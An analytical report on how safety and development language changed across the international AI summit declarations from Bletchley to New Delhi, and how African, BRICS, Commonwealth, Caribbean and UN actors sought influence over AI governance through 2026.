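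Elsewhere, governments used the firmer verb "resolve" when they promised to intensify cooperation on frontier risk and extend it to more countries, to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier safety, and to keep up an inclusive global dialogue. A developing country could therefore point to a stronger promise of a place in safety research than of help with its own AI.

Later texts used more supportive language. In Seoul, ministers said they were "committed" to AI education and saw a need for joint research with developing countries. In Paris, governments wrote that the new Public Interest AI Platform "will" support capacity-building projects, which is the strongest wording on capacity building in the four texts.

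### The seven pillars of New Delhi, clause by clause

| Pillar | What governments did | Who would have to act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Nobody in particular | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Took note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for spreading successful uses of AI | Whoever shares or copies a use | Voluntary |
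| Secure and Trusted AI | Recognised the Trusted AI Commons and the importance of industry's own measures | Industry, and users who adapt the tools | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | Took note of a network of AI-for-science institutions | Participating institutions | Voluntary |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Took note of a planned platform for exchanging knowledge | Nobody in particular | Voluntary |
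| Human Capital | Encouraged joint training and took note of principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Participating governments and organisations | Voluntary principles |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Stressed energy-efficient AI, recognised guiding principles and took note of an infrastructure playbook | The endorsing governments | Voluntary principles; the playbook is a reference work |

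"Voluntary" occurs ten times in fewer than 900 words. On access to AI resources, the charter offers poorer countries more than any earlier text. The Seoul text dealt mainly with access for small firms and researchers, and the Paris text covered the subject with one word in a list. But the charter aims only to "promote access", and no government with chips or data centres committed to sharing them.

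The New Delhi declaration mentions companies only under its pillar on trust, where governments recognised the value of voluntary industry measures. At Bletchley, governments had said that developers of the most powerful systems were responsible for the safety of those systems, including through testing and evaluation.

### What the drafts show

The language on loss of control began to soften while the first summit declaration was still in draft. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted a Bletchley draft of 16 October 2023, and The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) carried much of the same wording. Several phrases had changed by the time governments adopted the declaration.

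| Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" and reduce human control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or problems of control | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| Harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from the "most significant capabilities" |
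| AI "must" be trustworthy and responsible | AI "should" be trustworthy and responsible |

The final text kept the word "catastrophic" and strengthened "significant" harm to "serious" harm, but it dropped the reference to a system that seeks power over people. Nobody has published who objected to that reference. The European Commission is an unlikely source because, according to Milligan and Deutsch, it had wanted an approach that covered loss of control. Britain aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, which gave the invited governments nine days from the date of the draft.

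More is known about how the Paris statement was drafted. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the Commission took drafts to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. The final version of 4 February reflected their feedback. African, Asian and Latin American governments may have had similar chances to comment, perhaps through India as co-chair, but there is no comparable public record of this.

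*Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft of 30 January that is almost identical to the text governments adopted. The Council's copy of 7 February has a sentence about "mapping" AI governance where the leaked draft and the final text have one about discussions in international forums. Several versions were probably circulating at once. Otherwise, the last ten days of diplomacy, including the dispute over whether the United States would sign, barely changed the wording.

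The bigger cuts came earlier, and France had trouble keeping other topics in the text besides safety. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that successive drafts had become less ambitious on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. The drafts also gave more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD.

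The EU started late on the New Delhi declaration. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) lists a document dated 15 January 2026 for a meeting a week later. EU governments received the near-final text on 10 February, and a Council note presented it for endorsement three days later.

Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online reference page, describes the process behind the themes, in which seven working groups met between October 2025 and January 2026. Indian officials co-chaired six of them with other governments. These included Egypt and Kenya for AI resources, Brazil and Japan for safety, Nigeria and Switzerland for inclusion, the Philippines and Rwanda for human capital, and Indonesia and the Netherlands for economic development.

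India changed the names of two of the groups when it used them as pillars of the declaration. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that an "AI Safety Commons" also became the Trusted AI Commons during negotiations. DGA Group thinks outside pressure softened parts of the text, but it is a consultancy with clients in the field and names no source for this. The two renamed pillars fit its account, though, and both new names were already in the draft of 10 February.

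### Who can claim the clauses

The African delegations seem to have wanted Bletchley's clause on capacity building, but it has not been shown that they influenced it. Arise TV quoted Nigeria's technology minister, Bosun Tijani, who hoped to work with "long-standing allies" to deepen his country's capacity and knowledge. But he was speaking as the summit opened, a week after Britain's deadline for the wording, so his remarks do not show that Nigeria asked for the clause beforehand. Britain also had its own reason to include it. TheCable's *Nigeria joins $100 million global partnership to leverage AI for development* reported that Britain's funding partnership for AI in Africa was launching at the same summit. With that programme to announce, Britain would probably have welcomed development policies whether or not Nigeria had asked for them.

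Egypt and Kenya have a better claim to have influenced the New Delhi declaration's passage on affordable AI resources. The working group they co-chaired met on 18 and 19 December 2025, well before the February draft, so they could have asked for the passage. Its emphasis on access for all countries was also largely new. But India ran the group, had chosen the theme and wanted the result. Unless a record of the group's discussions shows that Egypt or Kenya proposed something India had not already proposed, they helped with the passage but cannot claim to have caused it.

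In Seoul, ministers agreed that testing methods should take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". The Bletchley text had no similar clause. It would help any country whose people use AI in Swahili, Hausa or Bahasa Indonesia, but Japan and South Korea, the co-host, also have an interest in tests that work in languages other than English. Many countries probably supported the clause, so it is hard to credit to any one of them.

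The declaration from India's own summit left out terms that India had promoted. At the Paris summit a year earlier, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks, The Wire reported, but the words "governance", "standards" and "risk" do not appear in the Indian text. Neither does "inclusivity", which was a central theme of his address in New Delhi, according to DGA Group. India may have changed its mind about some of this, but it seems more likely that it dropped the words to get more countries to sign.

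The United States is the country most likely to have removed those words. It had refused to sign a Paris text about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the American delegation in New Delhi, as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States had therefore already objected to at least some of this vocabulary, while India had been using "safe" and "inclusion" in its working groups, and the EU had accepted both words in Paris and had little reason to want them out. The evidence is circumstantial, since no American comments on the draft are public, but it is better than the evidence for most of the added clauses.

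### Why the safety language went

Hosts' priorities explain much of the change, particularly in Paris. The Bletchley declaration closely follows Britain's aims for the summit, which the UK government later set out as a shared understanding of frontier risk and a process for cooperation on it. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* identifies France's change of title from "Safety" to "Action" as the clearest sign of a turn towards adoption. Ministers in Seoul were already using the new name on 22 May 2024, more than five months before Donald Trump won the US election. The Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a French note from that November, opens with the "huge" opportunities of AI. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, later dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

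The new US policy explains less about the wording of the Paris declaration than one might expect. If France left out frontier risk to win an American signature, keeping "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title was an odd choice. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance*, a newsletter account based partly on rumour, reported that American guests were uneasy about safety, inclusion and sustainability. A year later in New Delhi, all three words were gone and the United States signed. American policy explains that change in vocabulary well, but the themes of access and adoption were India's own.

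The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned catastrophic harm and loss of control. The need for a text that both could sign has been given as a reason for some of the later weakening, but it had not kept those risks out of the Bletchley text. American policy changed afterwards. India delayed publication to collect more signatures, The Daily Tribune reported, but the wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so the delay added signatories without weakening the text further.

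The phrase "national sovereignty" was new in the New Delhi declaration. It occurs only once, but DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) counts it among the declaration's main emphases. France and the United States could both endorse the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. At the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the idea of sovereign AI to argue against dependence on a wholly American or wholly Chinese model, according to DGA Group. Kratsios defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and offered American technology.

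Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to test. Brookings called the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Around the time of the event, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion for AI infrastructure, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced investments or partnerships in India. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* noted that 70 European companies pledged €150 billion in Paris. A host seeking investment has good reason to keep demands on industry low. But no draft or account shows a company removing a clause, and the presence of leading developers at Bletchley did not stop governments from assigning them a "particularly strong responsibility". Commercial interest probably made a weak text easier for everyone to accept but did not determine which words were removed.

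### Did breadth dilute safety?

Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft Paris text said "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on testing by governments. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London security institute RUSI, reported that organisations held sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Critics also found the New Delhi text too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

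These complaints are well founded on safety, but they do not show that adding signatories weakened the language. Seoul's ministerial statement had as many Global South signatories as Bletchley's declaration, and it was more specific about biological weapons, deception and autonomous replication. In Paris the Global South's share of the signatures fell, yet the language on frontier risk was dropped. The total number of signatories rose as the safety language shrank, but the host also changed each time, and the US administration changed too. Four summits are too few to separate these causes. The European Policy Centre blamed the race between the United States and China, not the number of countries taking part.

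Britain gave a reason for not signing in Paris that sounds like the dilution argument. Euronews (2025) reported that it cited national security as well as its complaint about global governance, and the prime minister's office said it had been unable to agree to every part of the text. Britain wanted more in the text, while the United States wanted less. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned delegates that too much regulation would stifle innovation.

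Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which has no passage on global governance and little on security beyond a statement of its importance. That makes Britain's stated reason for not signing in Paris less convincing. Bradley had suggested before Paris that if the United States stayed out, Britain should consider staying out too. A wish to stay aligned with Washington would explain both decisions, although British officials did not give that as their reason.

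The reply to the critics is that the later texts widened safety to include harms that more people face, which is partly true of the Paris text. In Paris, governments discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time, welcomed an observatory to track it, and planned a network of observatories on jobs and working conditions. They also mentioned gender equality, consumer protection and market concentration. Nick Moës, head of the non-profit The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and matched recommendations his group had received in a consultation before the summit. Chileans worried about a data centre, or Kenyans who label data, would find more about their concerns in the Paris text than in the Bletchley text.

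But governments at Bletchley had also addressed everyday harms. They listed bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and human rights and called all of them "critically important". The Paris observatories were mostly a promise to study the problem. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Euronews that the Paris text didn't deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms", and RUSI also found both current and future harms "notably muted" in it.

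The reply fits the New Delhi declaration least well. That declaration does not mention bias, privacy, human rights or harm in any form, though it does recognise AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. It mainly widened access to the benefits of AI. For a country without data centres, lack of access may be a more pressing problem than a rogue model, but governments can promise to share a technology while neglecting its safety.

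Seoul's sentence on testing across languages is the clearest case of a broader definition of safety. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Hausa leaves Nigerians exposed to the misuse that worried the governments at Bletchley, so testing across languages addresses both the frontier agenda and the South's concerns. In New Delhi, the idea was dropped from the governments' declaration and included instead in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary agreements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI were among the companies that signed them.

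## Acting together through the African Union, BRICS, the Commonwealth and small states

Weak governments have good reason to negotiate as a group, because a summit host can usually do without the signature of Fiji or Malawi but will find fifty missing signatures harder to ignore. They first have to agree on a common text. Somebody then has to speak for all of them and press the same demand in meetings that other governments run, since a text that stays inside the group only records what its members already think.

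In climate diplomacy, for example, the Alliance of Small Island States called in 2009 for a limit on global warming of 1.5°C, when larger countries were mostly discussing 2°C. Island ministers repeated the figure at successive UN conferences, and in 2015 governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement as an aim. It helped that anyone could check whether a draft contained the number. The islands had far less effect on how much fossil fuel the large emitters burned.

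The African Union, BRICS, the Commonwealth and the small island states have not yet managed to do the same with AI, and their efforts stalled at different stages.

### The African Union and the Kigali declaration

African governments have done the most work on joint texts. The African Union's foreign ministers endorsed a *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. It is a development plan for 2025 to 2030 that begins with national strategies, governance bodies and fundraising, followed by larger projects. The risks it covers are mainly those of using AI in Africa, such as bias, job losses and harm to African cultures and indigenous knowledge.

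In April 2025, at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, about 50 African governments endorsed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, as did the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that works on digital policy. They announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and philanthropic money to pay for computing infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. They also announced an Africa AI Council to coordinate the work.

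The declaration contains little on frontier risk. This is understandable, since no African company builds frontier models and African governments have more urgent work for their officials. But this gap leaves the African Union without much of a common position when other governments discuss loss of control, biological weapons or testing the most capable models.

The council announced in Kigali was easier to set up than the fund, and Smart Africa named its first members in November 2025. The fund's $60 billion was a target, and the declaration did not divide it among governments or donors. However much the fund has raised, it has not ended the shortage it was meant to address. In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados were still asking for a way to give countries a basic level of computing power.

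African governments have also made little visible use of the declaration at the AI summits. About 50 of them endorsed it in Kigali, but only 12 signed the New Delhi declaration ten months later. The African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement before Kigali, is not listed as a signatory to the New Delhi declaration. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda helped run working groups for New Delhi, but as individual governments. They may have raised the Kigali demands there, but the New Delhi declaration includes no fund and no sum of money.

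The Kigali text lacks a specific demand like the 1.5°C limit in climate negotiations. Its most memorable number is a sum of money that others would mostly have to pay. A short clause, such as a minimum amount of computing time for African researchers or a requirement to test models in Swahili and Hausa before release, would be easier to put into someone else's draft and to look for afterwards.

### BRICS and South Africa's proposal

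BRICS has grown beyond its five original countries to include Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Unlike the African Union, it has a member, China, that is home to frontier developers. China's membership could give the group a way to reach companies such as Alibaba. It also means that any BRICS position on frontier AI needs the consent of a government with its own developers to protect.

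At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the UN at its centre, respect for each country's right to make its own rules, and wider access to the technology for developing countries. They also asked for fair competition, support for open-source AI, and protection for people when companies train AI on their data and creative work. They focused on who makes the rules and who gets the technology, and gave much less attention to how to test a dangerous model.

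All UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, ten months before the BRICS statement in Rio. BRICS leaders could add support for both, but it is hard to credit them with the UN bodies that followed.

South Africa asked for something more specific a year later. President Cyril Ramaphosa spoke on 13 September 2026 at the BRICS summit in New Delhi. According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he proposed that BRICS establish an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Four other measures would support it:

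- principles of meaningful human control
- mandatory reporting of serious incidents
- safeguards that become stronger as capabilities increase
- investment, at the same time, in developing countries' own AI capacity

Ramaphosa's reasons resembled the concerns raised at Bletchley. He said that the developers of the most powerful systems were themselves warning about advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons, autonomous action and systems that people may find difficult to control. He agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government oversight, as aviation, pharmaceutical, nuclear power and financial companies do. South Africa had not signed at Bletchley, in Seoul or at the AI summit in New Delhi. Though largely outside the summit series, it was asking for more than the last two summit declarations contained. In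 particular, the drafters of the February declaration had avoided the word "mandatory".

The proposal also combined stronger safeguards with more investment, two demands that governments often trade off against each other. Southern governments have tended to ask for access and leave frontier safety to others. Because Ramaphosa wanted both, it is harder to dismiss the safeguards as a way of holding poorer countries back.

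BRICS leaders adopted a New Delhi Declaration, which is separate from the AI summit declaration of the same name. But SAnews, the South African government's news service, presented the evaluation mechanism only as South Africa's proposal and did not report that the other members had accepted it. The declaration was already out when SAnews reported the speech that Sunday, so the speech was probably too late to change the text, although South African negotiators may have raised the idea earlier.

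If BRICS did create such a body, its reach would be uneven. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so evaluators in Pretoria or Brasília could test those without permission. To test closed models, they would need the developer's cooperation, which BRICS has no legal power to compel from American companies. China could make incident reporting compulsory for its own developers, but it is unclear whether it would share the reports with nine or ten other governments.

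### The Commonwealth has members but no common line

The Commonwealth looks well suited to this work because it includes Britain, India and dozens of small states with no other way to join the discussion. Its secretariat runs a Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which brings governments, companies and universities together to help members, especially small ones, use AI for development. The consortium works mainly on skills, data, infrastructure and national policy, and little of this concerns frontier AI.

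Commonwealth members have not acted as a bloc at the AI summits either. Britain refused to sign in Paris while 11 other members signed, and fewer than half of the members signed in New Delhi. They have made no obvious attempt to act together on AI, though members as different as Britain and Nauru were never likely to vote the same way on everything.

Commonwealth heads of government met in Antigua in early November 2026, three weeks before Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Shortly before the Commonwealth meeting, on 2 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. *PM meeting with Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists climate change, international debt and a dialogue on the slave trade among the subjects they discussed, but does not mention AI. This suggests that Britain did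 not consider AI safety a leading subject of its relations with Barbados, even shortly before the Bridgetown summit, though a short official summary of one meeting can't show what all the leaders discussed or agreed.

### Who came to Bridgetown

Caribbean governments had been asking for a larger part in AI policy before the summit. In July 2026 the Trinidad-based Caribbean Telecommunications Union stressed the need for a regional framework on AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reported that in September a Bahamian minister, Sebastian Bastian, asked for global AI initiatives to include small island states from the outset and warned that access to the technology would mean little to countries without the capacity to use and sustain it. These were requests for a common position, which the region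 had not yet written.

The islands did have a prominent speaker in Mottley, who was already well known for her campaigns on climate change and development finance. Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN on 23 November 2026. The public had little notice of it, as NationNews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) appeared on 31 October, just over three weeks before.

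The UN expected about 150 participants, some of them online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a report from the UN's news service. The expected participants included ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, members of the UN scientific panel, a senior US diplomat and Chinese experts. In the end, more than 250 people took part, from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

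The summit was not part of the series that began at Bletchley. Its organisers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan a negotiated outcome. They wanted to start a discussion of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argued that AI safety matters even to countries without AI companies, because the risks from models developed in a few places can spread to any country. He said many governments can neither test a model nor respond when something goes wrong, and cited World Bank figures that show high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mottley also treated safety and inclusion as one problem. According to 谭, she argued that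 a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

### What the summit adopted and what speakers proposed

The summit issued one text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The other ideas came from individual speakers or participants in the discussions.

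| Idea | Who put it forward | Standing after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| More investment in AI capacity in the Global South | The summit, in its Call to Action | An appeal, with no sum reported |
| A multilateral risk management framework within a year | Guterres | A request to UN member states |
| Regional pools of chips | Participants | A proposal |
| Support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control | Participants, according to Mottley | An appeal |
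| Payment by developers when their AI agents cause damage | Mottley, in answer to a question | Her own view |
| A right to cut off a model in an emergency | Mottley, in answer to a question | Her own view |
| Access to markets only for those who accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security | Macron | His own view |

The framework's status is slightly unclear. Guterres told reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown" for discussions on it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), but "we" could mean the UN, the two hosts or the whole summit. Since nobody had planned to negotiate a text, the safest reading is that he was speaking for the hosts and that the governments present had not committed themselves.

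The UN chief's deadline also varied. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) quotes an Al Jazeera report that he asked member states "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight. When he spoke to the reporters, he called for discussions to begin. Governments could satisfy the second request with a single meeting, but the first would require a finished text by about November 2027.

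Guterres said the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would get support to put these into practice. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Each country could use it to build its own safety institutions.

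These two descriptions are in some tension. Independent oversight of advanced models requires access to the models and some power to insist if a developer refuses, while a reference text for national authorities requires neither. A reference text would still be useful to most developing countries, since a small ministry could adopt a ready-made testing method instead of inventing one, but it would do little about a company that did not want to be tested.

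The chip pools had a narrower purpose, which was to give every country a basic level of computing power. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies cooperate to set up shared regional stocks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Sharing makes sense for a country like Barbados, where a national data centre would be expensive and often idle. But somebody has to buy the chips, decide which country hosts them and decide who can use them and when. The reports from Bridgetown name no donor or site. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for capacity building.

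### Who should get the credit

Barbados can reasonably claim to have influenced the agenda, because it held a meeting on AI safety in a region that had sent no government to Bletchley and put a small state's prime minister beside the UN Secretary-General. Its claim to credit for the framework is weaker, since Guterres had proposed it himself and could have done so elsewhere.

Guterres used one of them the next day, at a Security Council debate on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he called for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also said that accountability must reach the companies that build the systems. A group needs its spokesman to repeat its case in this way, but Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had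 not yet chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown. He promised to advise his successor to take up the control of AI. Member states can also raise it themselves at the next UN Global Dialogue and the Geneva summit.

Parts of the framework resemble what Ramaphosa had proposed ten weeks earlier, especially on independent evaluation and openness about incidents. Both men's speeches also make the comparison with aviation and nuclear power. These similarities are not enough to show that one borrowed from the other. Norway and Finland had also issued a call for the control of frontier AI models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November, and Macron had gathered signatures for a text of his own. With so many similar proposals circulating, the main ideas would probably have remained without any one government's involvement.

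### Liability and the right to say "no more"

Mottley's own demands were more original. allAfrica reported that, in answer to questions, she agreed that a frontier developer should pay for the damage if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to shut off the developer's models in an emergency. She said the right to stop using a model had to be "a condition of the sale". None of the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi gives a buyer's government such a right.

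The British government had considered its own kill switch and rejected it in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere or somebody there developed another. The two Commonwealth governments took nearly opposite positions within eleven weeks.

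They were partly talking about different dangers. If Barbadian hospitals or banks depend on a model that starts to behave erratically, a right to disconnect it immediately and nationwide would protect them, whatever happens in California. If a criminal abroad uses the same model to attack a Barbadian bank, disconnecting local customers would not stop the attack, and the British objection is sound. Mottley's other demand is more useful in that case, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. The bank would still have to prove which model was responsible and collect the money from a company that may have no assets in Barbados. Neither measure works well against a model whose weights anyone can download, since there may be no seller to sue or disconnect.

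A condition of sale also works only if the seller wants the sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer could lose almost nothing by declining its terms. Small states need a group to make this kind of demand. If Caribbean governments wrote an identical cut-off clause into all their contracts for AI services, and African governments copied it, developers might find it simpler to accept the clause than to negotiate with each buyer. Macron made a related argument from a stronger position when he said that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call for AI Security. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed it.

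Mottley did not seem to expect the companies to volunteer. According to allAfrica, she told the summit that the horse had "already bolted". In her view, restraining the concentration of power would take laws and regulation.

### Reactions

Finland was pleased with the Bridgetown summit. Its transport and communications ministry took the main message to be that AI development should be human-centred and well governed, with the benefits shared more evenly. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Her statement fits Mottley's remark about an international initiative to keep such models under human control, and it suggests that two rich Nordic countries got at least as much from the summit on frontier AI as the Caribbean did.

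Microsoft's Smith conceded that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South. That would benefit Microsoft, which sells AI services. Many Southern governments have also asked for it, which makes it difficult for them to present a common front against the developers.

Al Jazeera, in its report in Grenada Chronicle, was more sceptical and judged international regulation to be distant while the United States and China compete for the lead. In September, President Donald Trump had hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct. The industry was also divided, as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead.

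The American position will probably determine how much the framework can contain. At the New Delhi summit in February, the leader of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright, although the United States then signed a voluntary text. It might tolerate a framework on Gill's terms, as guidance that each country is free to use or ignore. The independent oversight that Guterres asked for would be much harder for it to accept.

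## Votes, speeches and new bodies at the United Nations

Every UN member state has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, so Nauru's vote counts as much as China's, and the Group of 77 has more than two-thirds of the votes if its members vote together. The Assembly's decisions on the UN's own budget and organisation bind members, but its other resolutions are recommendations that governments can legally ignore, and it has no authority over companies. It can therefore create and fund a scientific panel or an annual conference, but it can't order the United States to inspect a laboratory.

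A small state can also lead the drafting of a UN text. The Assembly's president usually asks two ambassadors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to run a negotiation as co-facilitators. They write the first draft, hear comments and decide what goes into the next one. Sweden and Zambia did this for the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain for the 2025 resolution on AI. But governments expect co-facilitators to be neutral, so Zambia could not simply write in its own demands. The Assembly also prefers to adopt texts by consensus, so a large state has a good chance of getting a sentence removed if it threatens to call a vote.

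### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States and China each led a resolution on AI in 2024, and each sponsored the other's.

| | Led by the United States | Led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Subject | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | International cooperation on capacity building |
| Sponsors | More than 120 countries | More than 140 countries |
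| For developing countries | Help with closing digital divides | Help with skills, infrastructure and technology |
| Most pointed clause | Stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Provide a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment |
| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

The American text was mainly about safeguards and human rights, although it also covered development. The Chinese text was almost entirely about development, and its clause on the business environment was probably aimed at American export controls on chips. Most developing countries did not have to choose between the two, and the lengths of the sponsor lists imply that at least 67 governments sponsored both.

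Developing countries can claim some influence on the agenda, because both powers offered capacity building to win their support. But neither resolution obliges any government to pay for capacity building or deals specifically with frontier models.

### From a proposal to two new bodies

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces the UN's new bodies back to a 2021 report in which Secretary-General António Guterres called for stronger governance of emerging technologies. In 2024, his advisory body on AI proposed an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future.

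African governments helped to protect the package on the day it was adopted. Russia and a few allies proposed a late amendment about interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. African governments have not managed to act together publicly like this at the AI summits. But the dispute was not about AI, and an amendment with so few supporters would probably have failed anyway.

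The Compact left the details to resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. By then governments had settled for less than the advisory body had proposed.

| Advisory body's proposal, 2024 | What governments had set up by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel | A panel of 40 experts with a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue once a year, for two days, without negotiations |
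| A global fund for AI | No fund yet; a study of voluntary financing and a proposal from Guterres |
| An AI office in the UN secretariat | An office for all digital and emerging technologies |

The limit on the panel's advice follows the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists also avoid telling governments what to do. The limit makes the panel easier for governments to accept, but it means the experts can report that a kind of model is dangerous and cannot recommend that anyone stop building it. The format of the Global Dialogue matters more for small states, because they are numerous enough to win votes but the Dialogue includes no negotiations that could lead to one.

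Money was another constraint. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the UN gave the Dialogue no new regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. This gives rich donors more control over the Dialogue than they would have if the Assembly had funded it from the regular budget.

Developing countries got their subjects onto the list of seven topics for the Dialogue. One is capacity, which includes helping them "build capacity in high-performance computing".

 

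The United Nations programme for Geneva pairs that topic with open-source software, open data and open models. Other items cover human rights, human oversight and the compatibility of different countries' rules. None of the seven items mentions frontier AI, though the list includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems.

### Who voted against the panel

The 2025 resolution passed without a vote, but the Assembly voted on the appointment of the panel's members. It approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries' governments. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Newsday described the United States as strongly objecting. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because the list included a Russian expert.

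The majority was overwhelming among those who voted, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote at all. Paraguay's vote shows that a developing country can side with the United States on this issue. The American objection did not stop the appointments. At the AI summits, by contrast, hosts have usually softened a text to get an American signature or gone without one.

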